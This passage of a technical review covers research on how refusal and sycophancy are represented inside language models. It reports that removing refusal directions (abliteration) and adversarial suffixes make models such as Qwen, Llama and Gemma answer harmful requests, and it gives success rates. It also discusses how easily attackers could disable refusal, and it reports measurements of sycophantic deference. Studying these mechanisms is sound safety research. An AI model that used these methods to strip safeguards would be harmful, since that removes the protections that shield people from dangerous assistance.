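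- Projecting out (1, 0) turns (4, 4) into (0, 4). The sum is 4, so the model answers.
- Projecting out (0, 1) leaves (4, 0), and the model answers again.
- Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48). The sum is 0.16, and the model answers.

Adding four units of any of these directions to (1, 1) pushes the sum above 5, so the model refuses the harmless request. The same is true of every other direction in the upper-right quarter. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though it has only one rule and removing one direction is enough to stop it from refusing.

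The toy model also shows why adding a direction is the easier test to pass. Any direction that raises the sum will cause a refusal if enough of it is added, and half of all directions raise the sum. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in the Qwen models. When the cones had many dimensions, most of their directions could still induce refusal, but many no longer suppressed it well.

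Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. In the toy model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by (−1, 1), and adding (−1, 1) to an activation leaves the sum unchanged. More generally, if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector doesn't change the output. Their proof implies that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, but it relies on a linear approximation, which holds best when the added vector is small.

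Their experiments covered five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, but not refusal. For each trait, they extracted one vector from the difference in means and another from the direction of greatest variation. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions but had similar effects on the output. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, they pointed partly in opposite directions, so either vector may not have had much effect. The mathematical argument is more convincing than these experiments. For refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for different categories of refusal differ but have similar effects when added.

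### Directions at right angles can still interact

Two refusal directions at right angles are not necessarily separate controls, because later layers can connect them.

Suppose that an activation has three coordinates. Direction v is (1, 0, 0), direction r is (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate holds everything else. The activation is (4, 0, 7), and the next layer adds a copy of the first coordinate to the second:

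(4, 0, 7) → (4, 4, 7)

Cosine similarity measures how closely the new activation's direction matches r. It is the activation's component along r divided by the activation's length. The length is √(16 + 16 + 49) = 9, so the cosine similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44. It would be 1 if the two vectors pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles.

Now project out v before the layer runs:

(0, 0, 7) → (0, 0, 7)

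Removing v leaves the layer with nothing to copy, so the cosine similarity with r drops from 0.44 to 0 one layer later. This happens even though the two directions are at right angles, because in this model the signal along r comes entirely from v.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, they trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

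They therefore proposed a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions v and r meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, r) = cos(x after removing v, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x after removing r, v)

where x is the activation at that layer. Because the standard compares later layers as well, it catches the copying in the example.

The researchers then searched for refusal directions that were independent of the difference in means and of each other, and found several. Each suppressed refusal better than a random direction, though those found later tended to be weaker. Removing more of them together made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests. Removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means, and the gains then tapered off. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such improvement.

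They also tested whether a prompt alone could affect one of these directions, since a direction that no prompt affects might play no part in normal behavior. They optimized adversarial suffixes partly to weaken the direction, and the suffixes made the model answer 36% of harmful requests, about as many as removing the direction did.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence does suggest several distinct signals, but these could all feed a single mechanism. For example, the toy model that refuses when its two coordinates add up to more than 5 could have a third coordinate that the rule ignores, and a harmful request could produce the activation (7, 7, 100). Removing either of the first two coordinates leaves the other at 7 and barely changes the activation's length, so the cosine similarity with the other direction stays at about 0.07.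 The two directions therefore very nearly meet the standard for independence, yet both contribute to the same sum. Removing either one leaves a sum of 7, so the model still refuses, while removing both stops the refusal. We would therefore also expect a gain from removing independent directions together if refusal followed a single rule with several inputs.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) allows for both possibilities. It describes several detectors that recognize different concepts and whose signals can reach the response through shared or separate circuits. Representational independence is mostly a test of whether the signals are separate. Wollschläger and colleagues enforced it only in the first 90% of layers, so the signals could have merged after that. They also trained all their directions toward the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from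 finding fully distinct mechanisms. However, they cite independent support from Pan and colleagues, who found several refusal directions in the shift that safety fine-tuning produces.

### How large a subspace does it take to control refusal?

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked how many directions a researcher has to use at once to control a behavior. They define the behavior's steering dimensionality as the dimension of the smallest subspace that can reliably both induce and suppress it.

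Their steerability score is the share of replies that show the intended change and are also coherent. Suppose that a model stops refusing in 45 of 50 replies but 10 of those are gibberish. The score is 35/50, or 70%. If S(k) is the score with a subspace of k dimensions, a behavior with dimensionality t should meet two conditions:

- Monotonicity: S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t.
- Saturation: S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k above t.

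Both conditions apply to adding the subspace and to projecting it out. If subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions scored 50%, 70%, 90% and 91% on both tests, the behavior would have a dimensionality of three. If they scored 90%, 91%, 90% and 91%, the dimensionality would be one, and the result would depend only on saturation because there is no smaller subspace to compare. A behavior whose scores stayed at 10% for every subspace would also meet both conditions, so the definition separately requires reliable control. Wang and colleagues set no numerical cutoff for "reliable".

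One study examined two kinds of refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first is the refusal of harmful requests that safety training produces. The second is refusal on instruction, such as when a model declines to explain nuclear fusion after being told to refuse everything.

For safety-triggered refusal, they compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For refusal on instruction, they took 200 harmless questions and compared a refusing answer with a cooperative answer to each. They then extracted subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from the differences in three ways:

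- K-means sorts the differences into k groups and uses the average of each group. With one group, this is the ordinary difference in means.
- SVD finds the directions that account for most of the differences' total size.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average difference first, then finds the directions along which the rest vary most.

The researchers tested whether a subspace could induce refusal by adding it while the model answered 50 harmless questions. They tested whether it could suppress refusal by projecting it out in four settings, with 50 prompts each: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

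Safety-triggered refusal needed only one dimension. Adding one direction came close to the best score, and larger subspaces improved little on it. Removing one direction also suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. K-means, SVD and PCA all worked as extraction methods in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama, possibly because it subtracts the average difference, which the difference in means keeps.

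The evidence for saturation is weaker in Qwen than in Llama. Projecting out three or five dimensions made Qwen's replies less coherent, which lowered its scores. These larger subspaces probably included directions that the model also uses for ordinary language. The finding for removal in Qwen therefore relies on comparing one dimension with two.

Even in Llama, removing one direction can reduce refusal without eliminating it. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) projected one direction out of Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals of harmful instructions fell from 68% to 20%. Whether one direction is enough therefore depends partly on how many remaining refusals a researcher will accept.

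By contrast, the subspaces from harmful and harmless prompts did little to suppress refusal on instruction, and even those that Wang and colleagues built specifically for it had little effect. In Llama, adding more than three of the K-means directions brought little further benefit, and projecting out as many as five was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, removing them changed how often the model refused but also made its replies much less coherent.

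Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that refusal on instruction has a richer geometry, but their Llama results suggest another explanation. One of the four settings used plain harmful requests, which Llama stops refusing after the removal of a single direction. The five-dimensional subspace built from refusing and cooperative answers failed even there. The extraction method therefore missed a direction that works, and it could have missed one for refusal on instruction too. The experiment shows that the particular subspaces tested, which had up to five dimensions, are inadequate, but not that every five-dimensional subspace would be.

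The compared subspaces also differed in a second way, because one set came from activations on users' requests and the other from activations on complete answers. Directions that distinguish a finished refusal from a finished explanation may reflect the text the model has just processed more than its decision to refuse.

### Models in which one direction is not enough

The single-direction result does not hold for every model. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models that write out long reasoning before answering. He trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and ranked directions by how sharply its prediction changed along them. He then removed the top one, three or five directions from each model.

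| Model | Harmful requests answered, intact model | One direction removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction accounted for most refusals in the smallest model but few in the two largest. Part of the effect in the smallest model may come from general damage, because removing random directions raised its rate from 22% to 45%. Removing random directions had no such effect in the larger models.

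The number of directions a model appears to need also depends on how well a researcher chooses them. The 8-billion-weight model answered 62% of harmful requests when Winninger's own three directions were removed, but only 28% when the three came from a cone he found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method. Removing several imperfect directions can also remove a single good direction that nobody has found. But four different methods for choosing a single direction had success rates of only 2% to 23% in this model.

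Noise can look like extra dimensions. In the earlier *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, Winninger cited as evidence for several dimensions the fact that probes trained from different random starting points found different refusal directions. When a reader questioned this, he replied that the differences came largely from a small dataset of about 120 examples.

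Model size alone can't explain the conflict with the results of Arditi and colleagues, whose largest model had 72 billion weights. Qwen3 is newer and writes out its reasoning, and either difference could matter. The results for the 14-billion-weight model are particularly hard to interpret. It kept refusing most harmful requests after losing five directions, and its general-knowledge score dropped for reasons Winninger could not explain.

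The extra directions also did little to induce refusal. In the 8-billion-weight model, adding the top direction caused refusals of harmless requests. The second worked on some requests but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. These results show that removing more directions suppresses more refusals, but they don't establish a steering dimensionality of three or five, because Wang and colleagues' definition requires a subspace to suppress the behavior when removed and induce it when added.

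### Three different counts

"How many directions control refusal?" can mean how many directions work alone, how many a researcher has to remove together, or how many distinct mechanisms the model has. One count can be higher or lower than another. In the toy model that adds two coordinates, every direction in a quarter-plane works alone, removing one direction is enough, and there is one mechanism.

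A second toy model behaves the opposite way. It refuses when either coordinate exceeds 1. Requests about weapons produce (4, 0), and requests about fraud produce (0, 4). Removing (1, 0) stops refusals of weapons requests but not of fraud requests, and removing any other single direction doesn't stop both. For example, projecting out the diagonal turns (4, 0) into (2, −2), which still triggers a refusal. A researcher has to remove two directions together to stop both kinds of refusal, because the model has two separate triggers.

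The table sorts the experiments by what they show about each count.

| Experiment | Directions that work alone | Directions to remove together | Distinct mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, 13 models | At least one per model; no search for others | One stops most refusals | Not tested |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, cones | Infinitely many, in cones of up to five dimensions | One stops most refusals | Unknown, since one mechanism can produce a cone |
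| Wollschläger and colleagues, independent directions | Several, some of them weak | Four or more beat the difference in means in one model | Several signals, which may merge later |
| Wang and colleagues, safety-triggered refusal | At least one per model, and probably several | One | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, refusal on instruction | None found | Unknown; the subspaces tested failed | Possibly different from safety-triggered refusal |
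| Winninger, Qwen3 | One in the smallest model; none found at 8B or 14B | Three stop most refusals at 8B; five do not at 14B | Not tested |

The one-direction result and the five-dimensional cones are compatible, because Arditi and colleagues found one direction that is enough to control refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues found many others that are also enough. But the Qwen3 results differ from the earlier ones on how many directions a researcher has to remove together. The studies used different models and methods, so this may be a difference between models rather than a failed replication.

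The distinction also matters for security. A five-dimensional cone gives an attacker more ways to disable refusal, because any direction in it is enough. Refusal is harder to disable when an attacker has to remove five directions together. The term "five-dimensional refusal" could describe either case, so it doesn't show how easily refusal can be disabled.

The number of mechanisms is the least certain of the three. To show that two signals have separate mechanisms, researchers would need to trace each signal's route to the response and find that blocking one route leaves the other working, which none of these experiments does.

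### Explained variance measures something else

Some researchers estimate the dimensionality of refusal from the variance of activations. PCA ranks directions by variance, and the explained variance of a set of directions is the share of the total variance that lies along them. If a few directions explain 80% of the variance, a researcher might call refusal low-dimensional.

This number needn't match any of the three counts. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 10 or −10 depending on the topic, and its second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the request is harmful. If both values are equally common in each coordinate, the variances are 100 and 1, so the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance. If the model refuses whenever the second coordinate is positive, the direction that controls refusal explains only 1%.

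*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula:

importance = variance × sensitivity

PCA measures how much activations vary along a direction, but not sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the activation moves along that direction. In OpenAI's language model GPT-2, 2 of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the residual stream's variance after an early layer. But keeping only the eight directions with the most variance, which account for about 95% of the total, ruins the model's predictions.

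In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) moved GPT-2's final activations the same distance along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions chosen for their effect on the output. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models he studied, however, the high-variance directions roughly coincided with those that mattered for prediction.

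Quemy also found that the number of dimensions needed depends on what a researcher wants to preserve. Six coordinates of GPT-2's activations were enough to estimate how uncertain the model was about the next token, but reproducing its full predictions took hundreds. His experiments concern next-token prediction, not refusal, but they are a good reason to distrust any dimension count reported without the test used to obtain it.

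In their forum post, Arditi and colleagues report running PCA on a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts together and finding that the first component alone separated the two groups. They called this strong evidence that refusal occupies a one-dimensional subspace. But the difference between two very different sets of prompts is likely to be the largest source of variation when they are mixed, regardless of how the model uses that difference. The tests that remove or add the direction are much better evidence.

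Maskey and colleagues compared correct refusals with mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They needed more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in the mistaken refusals, which they interpret as a higher-dimensional refusal signal. However, the mistaken refusals came from several tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and the activations varied strongly by task, so some of the extra components may describe the tasks. Barez and colleagues add that PCA's directions must be at right angles, while the features a model uses may overlap, so even a component related to refusal may not match a single feature.

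## Do all kinds of refusal use the same internal features?

The experiments so far mostly measured how models refuse harmful requests. Models also decline for other reasons, such as when a user asks them to transcribe a recording they can't hear, leaves out information they need, or asks what they had for breakfast. If all these refusals depend on the same parts of the network, a footprint measured on harmful requests describes refusal in general. One earlier result suggests they may not, because the subspaces that stopped models from refusing harmful requests had little effect when a model refused because of its instructions.

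Researchers have looked for features that different kinds of refusal share by using sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into smaller pieces called features. Counting the features involved in a behavior is also another way to measure its footprint. The evidence suggests that different kinds of refusal share some features but not all, though the counts are hard to trust.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

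A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as sums of a few learned features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths:

f = σ(Wx + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and σ sets negative results to zero. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

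x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each d is a decoder direction, a fixed arrow in the space of activations, and c is a constant vector. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. In a common version, training reduces the error while charging a price, λ, for using features:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Suppose the activation is (3, 4.1) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4.1 on the first two reproduce the activation exactly. A strength of 5 on the third alone gives (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the two-feature code has a loss of 0.71 and the one-feature code has a loss of 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Training therefore favors the single feature despite its small error.

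Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B, 32 times the width of its residual stream. They tried settings where 80 to 320 features fired at a time.

Nothing in this training marks a feature as belonging to refusal, so researchers have to pick the relevant ones afterward. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues did so in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* by comparing how often each feature fires:

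score = share of refused prompts on which it fires − share of answered prompts on which it fires

The refused prompts are ones the model correctly declines, and the answered prompts are harmless. A feature that fires on 40 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered prompts scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A feature that fires on all 100 prompts scores zero, even if it fires ten times as strongly on the refused ones, because the score measures only how often a feature fires. As with the difference in means, a feature can also score high by tracking some other difference between the two sets, such as their wording.

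### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer. The last category was meant to cover mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

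For each category, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They say the cosine similarity between these directions in Gemma is typically 0.4 to 0.6, but in their full table only 18 of the 55 pairs are in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.92, while a general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests have a similarity of just 0.13.

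Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. When the team drew new prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had an average similarity of at least 0.95. Topic probably doesn't explain them either, because every category covers many subjects. Ten of the categories also used the same pool of harmless prompts, which should make their directions more alike.

Even so, adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With a direction added at high strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of each kind. They conclude that the directions share a single trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests also means refusing more harmless ones.

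Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. At one moderate strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts with every direction, but its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. Much of that gap reflects how potent each direction is. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength of the crime direction to produce nearly the same refusal rates (100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones, against 98% and 66%).

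These results support a common trade-off in Gemma, but the paper leaves one result unexplained. At the weakest strength, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of harmless prompts, even though the test set was built so that an intact model would refuse 50%. The pattern is less uniform in Qwen, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about half of each group.

The directions differed more in the reasons models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, a model steered with the direction from personal questions replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. With the general safety direction, it said that stealing was illegal and immoral. Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 refusals sampled for the personal-questions direction, while Llama and Qwen most often gave a safety reason when steered with that direction.

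The team then removed a single safety direction, and the models still refused many requests outside the safety categories.

| Prompts | Gemma still refused | Llama still refused | Qwen still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Task the model can't perform | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| General safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
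| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |

The division between safety and other refusals is clear in Gemma but less clear in Llama, which kept refusing 43% of one set of safety prompts, about the same share as in the non-safety categories. The Llama and Qwen figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the 47 prompts in each category based on what Gemma refused. Llama may never have refused some of the incomplete requests, for example.

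The remaining refusals suggest that something besides the safety direction contributes to them, but a poorly chosen direction could also leave them in place. In another of the team's tests, one direction stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals, while another built from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped 76%.

### Is there a shared core of features?

Joad and colleagues used existing dictionaries for Gemma and Llama to see what the directions have in common. They found no dictionary for the exact Qwen model. For each category, they averaged the decoder directions of the ten highest-scoring features and added this average to the activations.

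This made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones, depending on the category. Ten randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects, so the score picks out features that can influence refusal. The match with the ordinary directions isn't exact, though. The crime features made Llama refuse 59% of harmful prompts and 98% of harmless ones, whereas the ordinary crime direction made it refuse every prompt.

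The number ten came from a search over sets of 1 to 15 features. Smaller sets gave unstable results, and larger ones added noise. Ten features worked best for steering, but refusal could involve many more.

For a broader comparison, the team listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each of the 11 categories in three of Gemma's layers, which have 16,384 features each. They report that 878, 893 and 882 features appear on all 11 lists. Those numbers can't be right, because any feature on all 11 lists must also be on both lists in a pair, and the paper's tables include pairs that share only 787, 767 and 731 features in those layers.

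The overlap is still far above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61 features. But some of the overlap may come from ties. A feature that never fires at the token position under study scores exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 features have positive scores, features that score zero fill the rest of each list, and a sorting program could pick the same ones every time.

The lists also contain more specialized features, some of which respond to harassment or threats and others to requests for audio transcription. GPT-4 labeled each feature after reading the prompts that activated it most strongly, so the labels depend on those prompts. It described one feature variously as detecting missing attachments, requests for malware, and requests to translate media. The same feature number appears across categories, but its labels give little idea of what the categories have in common.

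Different kinds of refusal may share a core set of features, with each kind adding some of its own. This would explain why their directions differ but have similar effects. The steering results partly support this explanation, but the size of the shared core is unknown.

### Mistaken refusals are more varied

The category meant to cover mistaken refusals doesn't isolate them. It draws on XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and according to Joad and colleagues, the unsafe requests served as the refused examples. Elsewhere in the paper, they compared harmless prompts that Gemma 2 9B refused with harmless ones it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for correct refusals.

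Maskey and colleagues found much higher similarities in other models, 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. Their prompts asked for harmless work on sensitive text, such as translating a sentence about violence. Since both the models and the prompts differed, it isn't clear which explains the different results.

Across the 11 tasks with a reported rate, how often a model refused by mistake ranged from 37% for translation to zero for decrypting coded text. Within each task, the activations for mistaken refusals lay close to those for answered prompts. Averaging the activations for mistaken refusals across tasks therefore mixes several small shifts that point in different directions.

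Mistaken refusals spread their variance over more components than correct refusals did. In Llama, the best single direction captured 47% of the variation among directions for mistaken refusals and 80% for correct ones. The gap was much smaller in the other two models, at 75% against 79% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% against 74% in Gemma 3 4B, so the evidence that mistaken refusals need a larger subspace is convincing only for Llama. Even there, the main experiments used only 48 mistaken refusals and 75 correct ones, with a single run each.

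In Llama, removing the general refusal direction cut mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A method fitted to each task did better on both measures, eliminating mistaken refusals and leaving correct refusals at 30%, though this was still less than half the original rate.

### A feature count depends on the dictionary

The number of parts behind a behavior depends on the unit being counted. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a single refusal direction to between 28% and 48% of the attention and MLP components before it, and to about half of the residual stream's coordinates. The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary, which is chosen by the researcher who trains it.

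In the three-feature example, the activation (3, 4.1) needs one feature, but it would need two without the third entry. Leask and colleagues give a similar example. A model that stores three colors and three shapes needs six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on using features favors the nine, even though the model has only six properties to represent.

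Features can also split as a dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three narrower features in a larger dictionary. They tested GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features and found that larger ones also contained information that smaller ones lacked entirely. They conclude that the choice of size is subjective and recommend trying several. A count of ten refusal features in a dictionary of 16,384 might therefore be three in a smaller dictionary and thirty in a larger one.

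Even with the same dictionary, the number of features an activation needs depends on λ, the penalty on features. If λ in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the two-feature code has a loss of 0.0071 and the one-feature code has a loss of 0.015, so the activation now needs two features instead of one.

A dictionary can also reproduce activations well without containing the right features. Researchers measure reconstruction with

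explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones a dictionary recovered. In their more realistic setting, four dictionary designs all explained about 71% of the variance, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The dictionaries mostly recovered the features that occurred most often. Refusals are rare in ordinary web text, so a dictionary trained on it could easily miss features that matter for refusal.

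*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model's refusal direction breaks into several features, and that only one of the dictionary's 32,768 features produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. But the dictionary came from the model's base version, while the experiments used the instruction-tuned version, so features that appeared during instruction tuning could be missing from the count.

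Reconstruction error can also distort a removal test. Joad and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero and feeding the decoder's output back into the model. In the three-feature example, zeroing the third feature turns (3, 4.1) into (0, 0), so the 0.1 that the dictionary never captured disappears too. If refusal depended on that 0.1, losing it would make the features look responsible. Running the model on the reconstruction with every feature intact would show how much of the effect comes from the error.

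### Which controls would make a count credible?

Random features are a useful control, but a random dictionary is a stricter one. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. If ten features from such a dictionary steered refusal as well as ten from a trained one, the number of features would be weak evidence about how the model represents refusal.

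A count should also include only features that respond to the behavior itself, not to words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that seem to detect reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, though the effect was small for some.

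A language model then searched for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated them, and it rephrased reasoning so that it no longer activated them. None of the 248 passed this test, but the test is strict, because the search could run for up to ten rounds and even a useful feature may have exceptions. The word-insertion result is the more serious warning for studies of refusal, especially since choosing features by how often they fired gave similar results.

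Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse codes may favor such words. Suppose an activation has size 5 along a direction for the word "wait", and 0.5 along each of 100 other directions that together represent the reasoning. Suppose also that the dictionary has one feature for each direction and that all the directions are at right angles. The reasoning part then has size √(100 × 0.25) = 5, the same as the word. With λ = 2, the best code lowers every strength by 1 and sets any negative result to zero, so the word keeps a strength of 4 while the 100 reasoning strengths all become zero.

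The equivalent test for refusal would put words such as "steal" into harmless requests and rewrite harmful requests without them. The results would be harder to interpret because the wording can change the refusal itself. In one of Joad and colleagues' examples, a model refused on safety grounds to explain how to erase evidence from a crime scene. When the question didn't mention crime, the model asked for clarification. A feature that fired only on the first version could be tracking either the word "crime" or the refusal.

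If a behavior needs as few neurons as features, a small feature count is no evidence that the dictionary has found better units than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that match verbs to singular or plural subjects. When they kept about 200 MLP neurons, under 0.05% of the total, and replaced every other MLP neuron's activation with its average, the model preserved the behavior almost perfectly. Dictionary features did no better than neurons.

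That result depended on the method. Measuring the MLPs' outputs instead of their hidden units gave circuits about 100 times as large, and an older way of scoring neurons left features with a small advantage. The main experiments covered grammar and state capitals, which are simpler than refusal. Chen and colleagues needed about 20,000 neurons to transfer most of a model's safety behavior, but they used a different test. None of these studies directly compared neurons with features on refusal.

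## How much of a network does sycophancy involve?

The estimate for sycophancy most similar to those for refusal is about 3% of neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto et al., 2026) retrained about that share of the MLP neurons in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Afterward, the models echoed the user's opinion much less on some tests and more on others. The 3% figure depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose. It is also unclear which kind of sycophancy the figure describes, because several studies suggest that sycophancy is a group of behaviors that rely on partly different components.

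### Where the 3% comes from

To collect examples, the team asked Google's Gemini model the same questions with and without a false belief inserted by the user. They kept pairs in which another model judged one answer sycophantic and the other not. They then chose neurons in four steps:

1. They ran the examples through Gemma and used ready-made sparse autoencoders to rewrite its MLP activations as features, in 9 layers of the smaller model and 11 of the larger.
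2. They trained a linear probe to predict from those features whether an answer was sycophantic.
3. They used the dictionary's decoder to turn the probe's weight for each feature into a weight for each neuron.
4. They ranked the neurons in all the chosen layers together and kept the largest weights until these made up 20% of the total, ignoring signs.

As an example of the third step, suppose the probe gives one feature a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1, and their decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), respectively. The decoded weights are 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, −1), so the second neuron ranks highest.

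The last step determines the size of the footprint. Suppose ten neurons have weights of 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 20. A 20% cut-off requires a total of 4, so the largest neuron is enough and the footprint is 10%. A 50% cut-off requires 10, which takes the three largest neurons, so the footprint is 30%. In the Gemma models, the 20% cut-off selected 2.8% of neurons in the larger model and 3.2% in the smaller. If the probe's weights had followed a bell curve, the top 7% of neurons would have held a fifth of the total, so the real weights are more concentrated than a bell curve, though not drastically. O'Brien and colleagues don't report what happens with fewer neurons, so neither 2.8% nor 3.2% is a measured minimum.

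The 3% may also count coordinates of the residual stream rather than hidden units. The decoded list has one entry for each coordinate of the vector that the MLP reads, and the researchers unfroze the matching columns of the MLP's two input matrices and the matching row of its output matrix. In the usual layout of those matrices, this selects residual stream coordinates. If so, the 3% is not comparable with the 5% of hidden units that transferred safety between models. It also seems to be a share of the chosen layers only. As a share of all layers, it would be about 1.1% for the smaller model, which has 26 layers, and 0.7% for the larger, which has 42.

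### What retraining those neurons did

The table compares the original models with two retrained versions. One had the selected neurons retrained, and the other had 48 attention heads retrained by an older method.

| Test | 2B original | 2B neurons | 2B heads | 9B original | 9B neurons | 9B heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP research opinions | 91% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 83% | 99% |
| Philosophy opinions | 90% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 61% | 99% |
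| Political opinions | 50% | 80% | 50% | 74% | 86% | 74% |
| Mirroring | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.34 | 4.25 | 1.80 | 3.64 |
| Picking sides | −0.28 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Attribution bias | 0.53 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Delusion acceptance | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 2.30 |

The percentages measure how often a model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated view, so lower is better. On the other four tests, a higher score also means more deference. For picking sides (the user against a friend) and attribution bias (the user's idea against someone else's), zero is neutral and a negative score means the model favored the other person.

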